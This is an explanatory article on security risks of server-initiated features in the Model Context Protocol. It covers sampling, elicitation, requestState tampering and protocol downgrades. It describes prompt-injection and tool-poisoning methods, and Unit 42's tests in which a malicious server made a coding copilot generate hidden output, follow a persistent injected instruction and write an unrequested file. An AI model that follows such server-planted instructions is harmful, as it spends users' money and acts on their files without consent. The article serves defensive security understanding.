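# Security risks of server-initiated features in the Model Context Protocol

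## What can a tool server ask a client to do?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced a large revision. By then, developers were downloading MCP's main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries most of them use to build on the protocol, close to half a billion times a month.

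MCP is best known for letting a language model use tools. The model calls a function, and a program called a server runs it and returns the result. Some features of the protocol run in the other direction. A server can request text from the user's model, send the user a question, supply prompts and background material for the model to read, and provide interface code for the application to display. Each of these gives whoever controls the server some influence over the user's side of the connection. This influence is useful, but it becomes a security risk if the server or the data passing through it is untrustworthy.

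### One tool call, and what can interrupt it

The user runs a host, which is an AI application such as a chat program or a code editor with an assistant. The host holds the connection to the model. For each outside service, it also creates a client, a component that talks to exactly one server. The server is a program, on the user's own machine or on the internet, that offers tools and sometimes data and ready-made prompts. In the design that Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out, the host decides which connections exist, handles the user's consent and keeps the conversation history. A server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

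The Model Context Protocol documentation uses travel booking as a running example. In the following exchange, the server only replies to a request from the client. A user wants to fly from New York to Barcelona on 15 June. The host passes the request to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model picks a tool called searchFlights and fills in the origin, destination and date. The client for the travel server sends the call, and the server queries several airlines and returns a structured list of flights. The host adds the list to the model's context, and the model answers the user.

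Now suppose the server is meant to return the single best flight but has no language model of its own. It can ask the client for a completion, which is text that the user's model generates from a prompt the server supplies. MCP calls this sampling. The server sends a list of messages, optionally with a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) and a limit on the length of the output. The client should let the user review the request before running it through the model and returning the text. The server then reads the chosen flight from the text and finishes the call. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes this as borrowing the client's model.

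The server may also need something that only the user knows, such as a seat preference or a phone number. Requesting it is called elicitation, and Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes for it. In form mode, the server sends a message and a description of the fields it wants, and the client uses them to build a form. In URL mode, the server sends a web address, and the client opens the page if the user consents. URL mode is for passwords, payments and other secrets that must not pass through the client. In both modes, the user can accept, decline or dismiss the request, and the client reports the choice to the server.

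A server can also use a feature called roots to ask which folders it should work in. The travel server might use roots to find out where the user keeps a calendar.

The flight search does not finish until the server receives the answer. Before July 2026, the server sent its question as a separate request while the original call was still open. Now the server includes the question in its reply, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

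### Requests, pushed messages and fetched content

Sampling, elicitation and roots are all requests that the server starts. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), every interaction begins with the client, and servers may not initiate requests on the wire. "Server-initiated request" is still a fair description, because the server decides whether to ask and its author writes the question.

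Notifications are messages from a server that require no reply. They report progress on a long task, carry log entries, or announce that the server's list of tools, prompts or resources has changed. They can still affect what a client does. For example, a client notified of a changed tool list may fetch the new one, which includes whatever descriptions the server's author has written.

The client also fetches content that the server's author writes. A resource is data, such as the contents of a file, that the server offers under an address and the client may place in the model's context. A prompt template is a ready-made prompt that the user usually picks from a menu or calls with a slash command. Server instructions are a short text for the model on how to use the server well. In the current revision, the server returns them when a client asks it to describe itself, according to Model Context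 Protocol's *Discovery* (2026).

A server can ask the most of a client through interface content. In January 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released MCP Apps, an official extension that lets a tool point to a page of HTML and JavaScript. The host fetches the page and shows it inside the conversation, in a sandboxed frame that restricts what the code can do. The app can still call the server's tools, open links in the user's browser, send follow-up messages into the conversation and, according to the announcement, "quietly update the model's context for later".

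Content that the client fetches from the server is included here because the security risk depends less on who sends the first message than on who wrote the text and code that reach the model and the user, and how much trust that material receives. A malicious form appears in a dialog drawn by the user's own application. A prompt template enters the model's context with the user's apparent backing because the user chose it, though the user may never have read it in full. An app's buttons appear in the middle of a conversation the user already trusts. In each case the server's author chooses the content, and the consequences fall on the client's side, where the user's model, files and accounts are. Ordinary tool results also put server-written text in front of the model, so the boundary between them and these features is not sharp. The features in the table below are additional routes, and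 several of them reach places that a tool result does not.

| Feature | Who starts it | Who should control it | What it reaches | In MCP since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Server | User, by approving or refusing | Model | 2024-11-05 |
| Elicitation | Server | User, by answering, declining or cancelling | User; in URL mode also the browser | 2025-06-18 |
| Roots | Server | Host, following the folders the user opens | List of folders, and through it files | 2024-11-05 |
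| Prompt templates | User, by choosing one | User | Model | 2024-11-05 |
| Resources | Host | Host | Model | 2024-11-05 |
| Server instructions | Client, on asking for the server's description | No one named; in practice the host | Model | Probably 2024-11-05 |
| Notifications | Server | Client, by opting in (all types since 2026-07-28) | Client, and the screen if the host shows them | 2024-11-05 |
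| Interface content | Host, after a call to a tool that has an interface | Host | Screen, user and model | 2026-01-26, as the MCP Apps extension |

The "probably" is there because none of the project's later change lists mentions the addition of server instructions, which points to the first revision.

The column on control shows who is meant to control each feature. Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024) already gave users control of prompts and applications control of resources, and the 2026 revision keeps that division. The first revision's Model Context Protocol page on sampling only recommends that a human always be able to deny a request, while the general principles in Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) require users to approve any sampling request explicitly. But the same document states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".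 A host that skips the approval dialog still produces valid messages, and the server cannot detect the omission.

Roots list the folders a server should work in, but they do not prevent a local server from accessing the rest of the disk. Only the operating system, or a sandbox around the server, can do that. The Model Context Protocol (2025) documentation recommends roots for preventing accidents, because they help "well-behaved servers stay in bounds".

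### Who declares what

A capability is an optional feature that one side of the connection declares it supports. Servers declare tools, resources and prompt templates. Clients declare sampling, elicitation and roots. The client declares sampling, even though the server uses it, because the client carries out the request.

A server must not request a feature that the client has not declared, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*. If the server cannot finish a call without that feature, it must return an error that lists the missing capabilities, as Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies. A client that declares elicitation without giving details has offered only forms, and it must name URL mode to receive web addresses. The official TypeScript SDK enforces declarations on both the client and the server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Handle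 requests from the server*, so compliance does not depend entirely on the server's author.

In the first revision, a client declared support for sampling once, while setting up the connection. The July 2026 revision has no setup exchange, so the client lists its capabilities in every request. Because each client connects to only one server, a host could in principle offer sampling to a server it trusts and withhold it from another.

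The capabilities that a server publishes do not show whether it will ask for completions or put questions to the user, so someone reviewing the server before installing it cannot learn this from its list of tools. When a client declares sampling, it means that the host can handle sampling requests, not that the user has agreed to any particular prompt. A client's declarations also do not always reflect a deliberate choice by the host's developer. For example, according to Model Context Protocol's *Support for MCP client features*, a client in the official Go SDK always has the capability to announce changes to its roots.

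Capability declarations also give a client much less control over fetched content. A client doesn't have to declare a special capability to receive a resource, a prompt template or a server's instructions. It protects the model by not fetching this content or not passing it on. MCP Apps are different because they are an extension, and extensions work only if both the client and the server opt in.

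### Three threat models

A threat model is an assumption about who the attacker is and what they control. Three threat models matter for these features, and they differ enough that evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In the first case, the server is malicious from the start. For example, someone publishes a flight-search server that does find flights but also contains an attack. The attacker writes everything the server sends, including the tool descriptions, sampling prompts, forms and interface code. The attacker also picks the server's name, which the protocol does not verify, so clients should not rely on it for security decisions. The attacker's obstacle is getting people to install the server.

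An attacker can also take over an honest server after it is installed, and a careful review at installation gives no protection against this. The attacker can steal the publisher's credentials and add malicious code to an update, or break into the machine that runs a remote server. Either way, the attacker gains all the powers of a malicious author, as well as the server's existing users and whatever trust they had in the earlier version. If the server is remote, nothing changes on the user's own machine, so there may be no update for anyone to notice.

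In the last case, the server is honest and its code is unmodified, but a third party writes something into the data it handles, such as a hotel review, a calendar invitation or a comment in a code repository. This attacker cannot make the server send a form or request a completion that its code would not have sent anyway. But if the server includes hotel reviews in its sampling prompts or offers them as a resource, the attacker's text reaches the model. This attacker can do less than someone who controls the server, but the attack is much easier to attempt because anyone can post a hotel review. Experiments in which researchers write a hostile server therefore show what a malicious author could do, and perhaps what a thief could do, but they don't show whether someone who can only post a review could do the same.

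Many of these attacks depend on prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hotel's reviews, and one review tells AI assistants to email the guest's itinerary to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction and has an email tool, it sends the itinerary. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model as one stretch of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which parts have the user's authority.

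Tool results and tool descriptions can both carry prompt injections without any of the features in the table. Injection through a tool's description is known as tool poisoning. The server-initiated features matter because they give an attacker more ways to inject text, and because some of them let the attacker address the user as well as the model.

### Revisions

The MCP project names each revision of its specification by date, and a finding about one revision may not hold for the next. The project published a list of changes for March 2025 and pages titled *Key Changes* for June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The features described here changed as follows.

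- 2024-11-05: The first revision includes sampling, roots, prompt templates, resources and notifications.
- 2025-03-26: Progress notifications gain a field for a descriptive text message.
- 2025-06-18: Elicitation enters the protocol, and tool results can link to resources.
- 2025-11-25: Elicitation gains URL mode, sampling requests can include tools, and servers can supply icons.
- 2026-07-28: Server requests move inside replies, clients opt in to change notifications through a single stream, and sampling, roots and logging become deprecated.

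## When may a server contact the client, and how?

Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server can ask the client questions only in its replies to three kinds of call. Earlier revisions also let it ask when the client had no call in progress. The official SDKs still support the earlier revisions, so a client may encounter either set of rules.

### Open streams, up to revision 2025-11-25

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which each request has an id that the response repeats. Up to revision 2025-11-25, both clients and servers could send requests.

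A local server usually runs as a subprocess of the host, and the two exchange lines of text over a channel called stdio. The channel stays open in both directions while the server runs, so the server can send a request at any time.

Remote servers use HTTP, in which the client has to send the first message. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) gave servers two ways to send their own requests within this limit. The server could answer a tool call with a stream, which is an HTTP response that stays open and delivers several messages in turn. It could send its own requests on the stream before the tool's result, and the client answered each one in a new HTTP message. The client could also open a stream without making any call, and the server could then send requests and notifications on it at any time.

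The rules on what these requests could be about were loose. They used SHOULD, which marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, rather than MUST, which marks a binding rule. Requests on a tool call's stream SHOULD relate to that call, while messages on the free-standing stream SHOULD be unrelated to any call in progress. If a client had declared sampling and left a free-standing stream open overnight, a server could request completions from the user's model during the night without breaking these rules. Support for the free-standing stream was optional for both clients and servers, so server authors could not rely on it.

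### SEP-2260: every request needs a call behind it

The MCP project changes the protocol through numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). In February 2026, its transports working group wrote SEP-2260, Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026). The proposal says a server MUST NOT send sampling, elicitation or roots requests except while it is working on a client request, such as a tool call. It exempts only the ping, which checks whether the other side is still there.

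In the proposal's example of forbidden code, a server starts a background task that asks the client for a completion every 60 seconds, with no call in progress. The server may still make the same request inside a tool that needs the completion to finish the call.

One engineering argument for the restriction is that a transport no longer has to keep a permanent path open from server to client. The working group also argued that users would understand a prompt better if it followed from something they had started, and that a client could better decide whether to share information if it knew which operation the information was for. The group considered a milder SHOULD NOT and a capability flag for servers that needed free-standing requests, but it rejected the flag because it knew of no demand for one.

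The group also expected the ban to break very little. It scanned GitHub and found that every existing implementation already kept its requests inside client calls, except for a contrived scenario in one repository by the proposal's own author. The proposal doesn't give the number of repositories or the search method, and a scan of GitHub misses private code. The proposal also advises developers who send unsolicited requests just after connecting, "typically URL Elicitation", to move them into a later call, so the group seems to have expected some real uses. The scan is decent evidence that the ban disrupts honest developers' work very little, but it isn't evidence about malicious servers, whose developers have no reason to follow common practice.

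A client that receives a server request with no call outstanding SHOULD return error -32602 (invalid parameters). This check is coarse on the older revisions because, as the working group acknowledged, MCP's message format did not enforce the link between a request and a call. If a tool call is running on a stdio connection, the client cannot reliably tell whether an incoming server request relates to that call.

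### The end of sessions and the handshake

SEP-2260 restricted when a server could send requests to the client. Another proposal, SEP-2322, changed how those requests are delivered, mostly because open streams work badly for large services. A busy remote server runs as many identical copies behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming messages among them. In the proposal's example, copy A receives a tool call, opens a stream and asks the user a question. The answer arrives as a new HTTP message, which the load balancer may deliver to copy B, which has no record of the call. The operator can fix this with a database that all copies share, or by always routing a client to the same copy, but each option is expensive or fragile. Copy A also has to keep the call in memory until the user answers, which could take days or never happen. According to the proposal, these problems kept adoption of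 elicitation, sampling and roots very low, or blocked it, for many remote servers.

Two related proposals removed the other state a server had to store. Up to revision 2025-11-25, a connection began with a handshake in which the client and server exchanged protocol versions and capabilities. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client included in every later message.

SEP-2575, a Model Context Protocol proposal, removed the handshake and the ping. Without a handshake, every request now carries the client's version and capabilities, and the server must not infer them from an earlier request. A client that needs to know what a server offers can call server/discover first. According to the proposal, removing the handshake also means that servers have to authenticate and authorise every request separately.

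SEP-2567 removed sessions. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reported that clients had never defined sessions consistently. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications opened one at launch, and web clients typically opened one per page load. If a server stored a shopping basket in the session, the basket could disappear between two calls or appear in an unrelated conversation.

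Servers can now create a handle instead, such as a basket number that a tool returns and the model passes back in later calls. Handles end up in chat logs and in the prompts of other agents, so having one should not be enough to use it. Alexander recommends that a server with user accounts check on every call that the handle belongs to the user. A server without accounts can check only the handle itself, so it should generate handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and let them expire.

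### One request in two calls

The July 2026 pattern is called a multi round-trip request. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear old drafts out of a folder, and the model picks a tool to do it. The client sends the call below. The messages shown here omit the version, the capabilities and some other required fields.

```json
{ "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "delete_drafts",
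              "arguments": { "folder": "reports" } } }
```

The server finds three files and needs the user's confirmation, so it ends the call with an InputRequiredResult:

```json
{ "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm": { "method": "elicitation/create",
                   "params": { "message": "Delete 3 files?" } } },
    "requestState": "(opaque string)" } }
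```

The inputRequests field lists the server's elicitation, sampling or roots requests, each complete and under a name the server chose, here "confirm". The requestState field holds whatever the server needs to resume the work, here the current step and the names of the three files. The client must return this string unchanged and must not read it.

The client shows the question and the user accepts. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached:

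```json
{ "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "delete_drafts",
              "arguments": { "folder": "reports" },
              "inputResponses": {
                "confirm": { "action": "accept",
                             "content": { "confirmed": true } } },
              "requestState": "(the same string)" } }
```

The id is new because this is an independent request. Any copy of the server can handle it, since the message contains everything needed to finish. The server deletes the files and returns an ordinary result with resultType "complete".

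A server may need more than one round of questions. In an example from Model Context Protocol, a tool marks a software bug as resolved in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's project tracker. The tracker's rules require a reason, so the server asks for one. The user picks "Duplicate", and another rule then requires the number of the original bug, so the server asks again and includes the first answer in requestState. A server can also return requestState without asking anything. An overloaded copy of the server can do this to hand half-finished work back to the client, which then retries and may reach a less busy copy.

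The Model Context Protocol allows a server to return an InputRequiredResult for only three client calls: tools/call, which runs a tool; prompts/get, which fetches a prompt template; and resources/read, which reads a resource. A server can't, for example, respond to a request for its list of tools by asking for input. The server sends notifications about changes separately, on a stream that the client opens with subscriptions/listen.

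URL mode works the same way. In revision 2025-11-25, a server could notify the client when the user had finished on the web page. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists that notification as removed, and the client now checks by retrying the call.

### Why a server must distrust its own requestState

The earlier threat models all concern attacks that reach the user through a server, but with requestState the client can attack the server. The operator of a remote server doesn't control the software that connects to it. An honest client returns the requestState string unchanged, but a dishonest one can edit it, invent a new one or resend an old one. The final Model Context Protocol rules therefore require servers to treat requestState as input from an attacker.

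Körbächer gives an example that fits the deletion tool. The state contains the step number 1, the names of three files and the operation "delete". The server has encoded it in base64, which looks scrambled but can be decoded by anyone. A hostile client changes the step to 2, the point after confirmation, and replaces the three file names with the name of the server's system file of user accounts. The server reads the edited state and deletes that file as if the user had agreed, although no one saw a confirmation dialog.

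It is easy to leave requestState unprotected by mistake. The May 2026 announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) illustrated the new pattern with a requestState that decodes to plain text containing a step number and three file names. The example in the final specification uses a placeholder for a protected string instead.

To prevent tampering, the server can add a code computed from the state and a secret key (an HMAC), or encrypt the state in a way that also reveals changes (AEAD). When the string comes back, the server checks it and rejects it if the check fails. The server must protect the state this way if it affects authorisation, access to resources or business logic. It may skip this protection only when tampering could do nothing worse than make the request fail.

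Someone who finds Alice's genuine string in a log might still send it from another account, or Alice might attach her approval for one folder to a call about a different folder. Under the final specification, the server therefore SHOULD put the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call inside the protected string, and check all of them when the string comes back. The accepted version of SEP-2322 had a MUST for tying user-specific state to the user, so the final text is weaker on that point. The final text is stricter about tampering, for which SEP-2322 had only recommended encryption.

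These checks together do not stop a client from using an approval twice. For example, a user confirms a refund of 80 euros, and the client sends the confirmed call to the refund tool twice within a minute. Both times, the protection code is valid, the user and the arguments are the same, and the string has not expired, so a server that checks nothing else pays 160 euros. Where an approval must count only once, the specification therefore requires the server to record which approvals it has already used. Such operations need storage shared by all copies of the server, which the new design otherwise avoids.

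Protecting requestState also does not prove that a person agreed. The user's answer travels in inputResponses, which the client writes, so the server can verify that it sent the question but not that the user gave the answer. Elicitation can protect users from a mistaken click or a model action they didn't want, but the server still has to check that this account is allowed to delete these files.

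How much of this work falls on the server's author depends on the SDK:

- In Python, the Model Context Protocol SDK's standard server class encrypts the state by default and ties it to the call, the question and a limit of 600 seconds. It also ties the state to the user if the SDK has checked the user's login. The default key exists only inside one process, so operators who run several copies must supply a shared key. The SDK's low-level server class sends the state unprotected unless the author adds the protection.
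- In TypeScript, authors have to switch protection on. The helper described in Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* signs the state but does not encrypt it, so the client can still read the contents.
- In Ruby, protection is also optional. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, it encrypts the state and ties it to an expiry time, the method, the target and the arguments. The user is not on that list.

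### What the new pattern prevents, and what it still allows

The Model Context Protocol's release-candidate announcement promises that a user is "never prompted out of nowhere". On a connection that actually uses the July 2026 revision, this is true in the narrow sense that the server cannot send a free-standing request, so a client receives no questions unless it makes a call. The overnight requests for completions are no longer possible. Servers also no longer have to hold a stream open while waiting for someone to answer. Each round is now a separate HTTP message, so, as Körbächer notes, operators can count the rounds in their ordinary access logs.

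A server's question can still seem unprompted to the user. According to the announcement, every question follows from something that users "(or their agent) started", but an agent may make dozens of tool calls that its user never looks at. A host may also read resources on its own, and resources/read is one of the three calls that a server can answer with a question.

The rules do not require a server's request to have much to do with the client's call. They tie the request to the call by its place in the exchange, and no part of the message shows why the server needs the answer. In a sample exchange that SEP-2322 describes as contrived, the client asks for the weather in New York and the server replies by asking for the user's GitHub username. Every message in that exchange is valid. A malicious flight-search server could likewise answer an ordinary search with a request for personal details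 or a sampling prompt unrelated to flights. To catch the mismatch, the client would have to read the request's content or show it to the user along with the tool's name.

The Model Context Protocol also explicitly allows a server to return an InputRequiredResult on repeated attempts at the same call until it has the information it needs. Honest servers need this when a user leaves a required field blank, but a malicious server can use it to wear down a user who keeps refusing, or to run one sampling prompt after another at the user's expense. Körbächer points out that nothing in the protocol stops a server from answering this way forever, and advises server authors to limit the number of rounds. A malicious author will ignore that advice, so the client needs its own limit.

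One advantage over the old design is that a client can drop a suspicious question without leaving an unfinished call waiting on the server. The original call has already ended when the question arrives, and the server must not assume that the client will answer or retry.

### SDKs that answer automatically

Most developers will not write this exchange by hand. In the Python SDK, the host's developer registers one function each for elicitation, sampling and roots. When an InputRequiredResult arrives, the SDK runs the matching function for each request in it and repeats the call with the answers, continuing until it gets a final result. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the intermediate rounds are invisible to the calling code. The TypeScript SDK works the same way, as does the Ruby client described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*.

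The function that the host's developer wrote therefore determines whether a person sees the question. The sample elicitation function in the Python documentation accepts every question and returns a fixed answer. This is fine for a tutorial, but a host that shipped such a function would report to servers that its user had agreed to questions nobody saw. Developers who need more control can run the loop themselves to log each request, refuse certain kinds or limit the total time.

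All three SDKs stop after ten rounds by default. This prevents endless loops but is a weak defence against abuse, because the count restarts with each call. A round can also contain several requests, and the protocol sets no maximum. Ten rounds with five sampling requests each would produce 50 completions from one tool call.

SDKs also have to handle clients and servers that use older revisions. An older client can't interpret an InputRequiredResult from a server written in the new style. Some SDKs solve this with a shim, a layer of code that translates between the two styles. The TypeScript shim sends each question as an old-style request linked to the call that caused it, collects the answers, and runs the tool's code again. Model Context Protocol limited the shim to eight rounds, fewer than the client's ten, because the shim has to keep a connection open the whole time. Each question can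 wait up to ten minutes for an answer.

| SDK | Rounds before the client stops | New-style server with an older client |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 10 | Shim on by default, up to 8 rounds |
| Python | 10 | Error if the server's code returns an InputRequiredResult directly |
| Ruby | 10 | Shim on by default, up to 8 rounds |
| C# | Not stated | Shim on connections that keep a session, up to 10 rounds |

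The C# SDK also keeps part of the old behaviour on the new revision. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*, a page in the SDK's documentation, states that a local server can still send free-standing elicitation, sampling and roots requests over stdio, even after both sides have agreed on the July 2026 revision. This conflicts with the specification, which rules out server requests on every transport. A TypeScript client on the new revision drops such requests, so a C# server that sent them would get no answer. The C# page still has a warning from before the revision became final, and the SDK may have changed since.

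A malicious server can also exploit backward compatibility to make a client use the old rules. The TypeScript client uses the 2025 handshake unless its developer opts in to the new revision. With the automatic setting, it first sends server/discover and falls back to the handshake if it doesn't recognise the reply as modern, except in cases such as login failures and server errors. The C# client prefers the new revision but also falls back. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) rules recommend this kind of fallback for clients that support both generations, because they otherwise couldn't reach older servers.

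The server's first reply determines which rules apply. A malicious server can answer as an old server would, which lets it send requests when no call is in progress. Developers using the TypeScript SDK can prevent this by restricting the client to the 2026-07-28 revision, but the client then can't connect to servers that haven't upgraded. A client that has to accept older servers can still apply the check from SEP-2260 and refuse any request that arrives when no call is in progress.

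## What can a malicious server do with the user's model?

When a client accepts a sampling request, it runs a prompt written by the server on a model the user pays for, then sends the answer back to the server. A malicious server can use this to get its own work done at the user's expense. Whether it can also reach the user's conversation, files or other tools depends on what the host adds to the prompt and what happens to the answer.

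The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, but it stays in the specification for at least twelve months after that release. Sampling still works on every revision that the Model Context Protocol Python SDK supports, according to the SDK's documentation page *Sampling and roots*.

### The request, field by field

Suppose the flight-search server has found 40 flights and wants the user's model to choose one. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), it could include this request in its reply to the tool call:

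```json
{ "method": "sampling/createMessage",
  "params": {
    "messages": [
      { "role": "user",
        "content": { "type": "text",
                     "text": "Choose the best of these flights: ..." } } ],
    "systemPrompt": "You compare flights for travellers.",
    "maxTokens": 300,
    "temperature": 0.1,
    "modelPreferences": {
      "hints": [ { "name": "claude" } ],
      "costPriority": 0.8,
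      "speedPriority": 0.5,
      "intelligencePriority": 0.3 },
    "includeContext": "none" } }
```

The server composes the conversation in the messages field. Each message has a role, either "user" or "assistant", and contains text, an image or audio. The role doesn't show who wrote the message. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) points out that the server's text reaches the model in the same format as something the user typed. The server can also write the "assistant" messages, so it can show the model an invented history in which the model has already agreed to an unusual task.

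The server must set the maxTokens field, which limits the length of the answer in tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write. In English, 1,000 words come to roughly 1,300 tokens. The specification sets no maximum for this value, and the limit doesn't cover the prompt, which can be as long as the model accepts.

A server can't demand a particular model, because the user may not have it. It can only state preferences, through hints and priorities. Hints are parts of model names, listed in order of preference. The three priorities are numbers between 0 and 1 for low cost, speed and capability. To steer the client towards the most expensive model, a malicious server could set the capability priority to 1 and the cost priority to 0. The client makes the final choice, but the specification's security considerations advise clients to respect a server's hints, even though a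 server may be hostile.

The client has a good deal of freedom over the other fields as well:

| Field | What the server sets | What the client may or must do (2026-07-28) |
|---|---|---|
| messages | The conversation the model reads | SHOULD let the user view and edit it |
| systemPrompt | Standing instructions for the model | MAY change or ignore it without telling the server |
| maxTokens | Upper limit on the answer | MUST respect it |
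| modelPreferences | Hints and priorities | Chooses the model; SHOULD respect the hints |
| temperature, stopSequences, metadata | Randomness, stopping points, provider settings | MAY change or ignore them |
| includeContext | Extra context the client should add | MAY change or ignore it without telling the server |
| tools, toolChoice | Tools the model may call | Receives them only if it has declared support |

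Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025), the page for the November 2025 revision, doesn't discuss changes to the system prompt, but an older schema comment in Go's source repository allowed a client to modify or omit the prompt.

The client's answer contains the generated text, the reason the model stopped, and the model's name. The name is useful to an attacker because prompt injections that work on one model often fail on another.

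### What the user is supposed to review

The specification recommends that the application SHOULD let the user view and edit the prompt before the model runs, and SHOULD show the user the answer before the server receives it. The overall rule is that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a sampling request. The wording is the same in the November 2025 and July 2026 revisions.

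Because these are recommendations, a client that skips both reviews still complies with the sampling page, though not with MCP's stricter general principles. The page also leaves the design of the review to the application, as "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model". Its few binding rules for clients include respecting maxTokens and handling sensitive data "appropriately", which MCP does not define.

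Reviewing every step would also be tiring. In the specification's diagram of a question about the weather in Paris and London, the user approves four things: the request, the model's tool calls, the continuation and the final answer. A request to summarise code can contain a whole source file, with the server's instructions before or after it. A user who opens that prompt has to find one malicious sentence among hundreds of lines, and most users probably won't look.

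If the user refuses, a client on the July 2026 revision can drop the request, while one on the November 2025 revision should return a user-rejection error. Either way, the server can ask again on the next tool call.

### Tools inside a sampling request

The November 2025 revision let servers include tools in a sampling request. *Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025) proposed the change, which became SEP-1577. Previously, a server could get the user's model to call tools only by describing them in the prompt and parsing the intended calls from the model's text output.

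The exchange works like this:

1. The server sends its messages with a list of tool definitions. Each has a name, a description and the inputs the tool takes.
2. The client runs the model. If the model wants to use a tool, the completion contains the tool's name and the chosen inputs, and its stop reason is "toolUse".
3. The client returns the completion to the server, and the server runs the tool.
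4. The server sends a new sampling request that contains the whole exchange so far and the tool's result. The steps repeat until the model gives a final answer or someone stops the loop.

The toolChoice field sets whether the model may use the tools, must use at least one, or must not use any. Honest servers often offer a single tool and force the model to call it, so that the answer arrives in fixed fields that a program can read.

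The server runs the tools it defines in a sampling request, so this feature doesn't by itself let a malicious server run the user's other tools. According to Model Context Protocol, these definitions don't have to match tools the server has registered, so a server can invent a tool for one request that won't appear in any list the user has reviewed.

The server gains an agent. Chafik describes the purpose as letting servers run their own agent loops "using the client's tokens", under the user's supervision. A malicious server on the user's machine can already read files with its own code, but a simple program is bad at judging which of 10,000 documents are worth stealing. With a tool loop, the server could have the user's model sort them. The model might refuse, and a user who reviewed the requests might notice, but the attacker wouldn't need to pay for a model or include an API key in the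 malicious program.

A host could make the loop more dangerous by adding its own tools. Chafik discusses a design in which the user lets a sampling request use tools from other connected servers. A client could do this alone, without any change to the protocol. Chafik warns that a user who approved a Gmail tool by mistake would give the requesting server access to private emails through the model's answers.

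### Three attacks on a coding copilot

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious server could do with sampling on a widely used coding copilot, which it did not name. The server sent its sampling requests directly to the client, so the experiments concern the protocol revisions before July 2026. The new revision barely changes what a request contains, so a server could still send the same prompts.

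The researchers turned Anthropic's "everything" server, a demonstration program that exercises all of MCP's features, into a malicious server with a working code summary tool called code_summarizer. When the user asked the copilot to summarise the open file, the copilot called the tool, which sent the code and a summary prompt to the user's model through sampling. For each attack, the researchers added a different instruction to the end of that prompt.

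**Hidden output.** The added instruction asked the model to write a short story after the summary. The model wrote both, but the user saw only the summary. The provider billed the user for the extra output, which Unit 42 put at about 1,000 words. The story appeared in the server's console output, where few users would look.

Unit 42 cautioned that the story was hidden because the copilot condensed the tool's output into a brief summary before displaying it, and that other hosts might show the full text or warn about it. This caveat matters for this particular server, which evidently included the story in its output. However, a server receives the completion before the host sees any tool result, so it could remove the story itself. Even a host that displayed every tool result in full would then show a normal summary.

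**A persistent instruction.** Here the added text told the model to include in its answer an instruction to talk like a pirate. That instruction became part of the conversation along with the summary. When the user then asked the copilot to suggest improvements without using any tools, it replied in pirate speech. It called no tool for that question, so the effect must have come from text already in the conversation. Pirate speech is harmless, but an attacker could try the same method with a less obvious instruction, such as one to recommend a certain software package.

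**An unrequested file write.** The last prompt told the model to use writeFile, a tool that saves text to a local file. The copilot called the tool and wrote a file that the user hadn't asked for. The model's answer mentioned the file, but the mention was buried in the summary. In the experiment, the malicious server supplied writeFile, but Unit 42 notes that another server, such as the common filesystem server, could supply it.

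Unit 42 showed that the attacks can work on one product. It doesn't name the model, state how many attempts each attack took, or describe a dialog in which the user approved the sampling requests. The results aren't enough to estimate how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

### Where the completion goes

It is easy to picture a malicious sampling prompt landing in the user's chat, but the chat and the sampling request are separate calls to the model. Under the July 2026 revision, a completion takes this route:

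1. The host's main model calls a tool, and the server replies with a sampling request.
2. The client sends the server's prompt to a model, which may or may not be the one in the chat.
3. The client repeats the tool call with the completion attached.
4. The server's code reads the completion and writes a tool result.
5. The host adds the tool result to the main conversation. The main model reads it there and answers the user.

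In the older revisions, the tool call stays open throughout, but the completion still passes through the server's code before anything reaches the main conversation.

The server's code decides what the main model receives. In an example from the Python documentation, a bookshop tool has the model write a one-sentence description of a book and returns the text unchanged. A malicious tool could alter the text, withhold part of it or ignore it.

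The sampling call also initially contains very little worth stealing. If the client adds no context or tools, the model receives only what the server wrote. A prompt injection normally works by overriding the user's instructions, but this call contains none. The Model Context Protocol rules recommend that clients not retain messages from one sampling request for the next, so an injected instruction should not carry over. To affect the user's later questions, it has to enter the main conversation, usually through a tool result.

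### Which attacks need sampling?

A malicious tool can write any text into its result, with or without a model's help. A useful test for each of Unit 42's attacks is therefore whether it would still work if the server put the same text directly into the tool result.

The pirate instruction probably would have worked without sampling. The copilot followed it because it was in the conversation, and the server could have put it there without asking a model to repeat it. Maloyan and Namiot's attacks through tool results succeeded without sampling, including in a comparison system that didn't use MCP.

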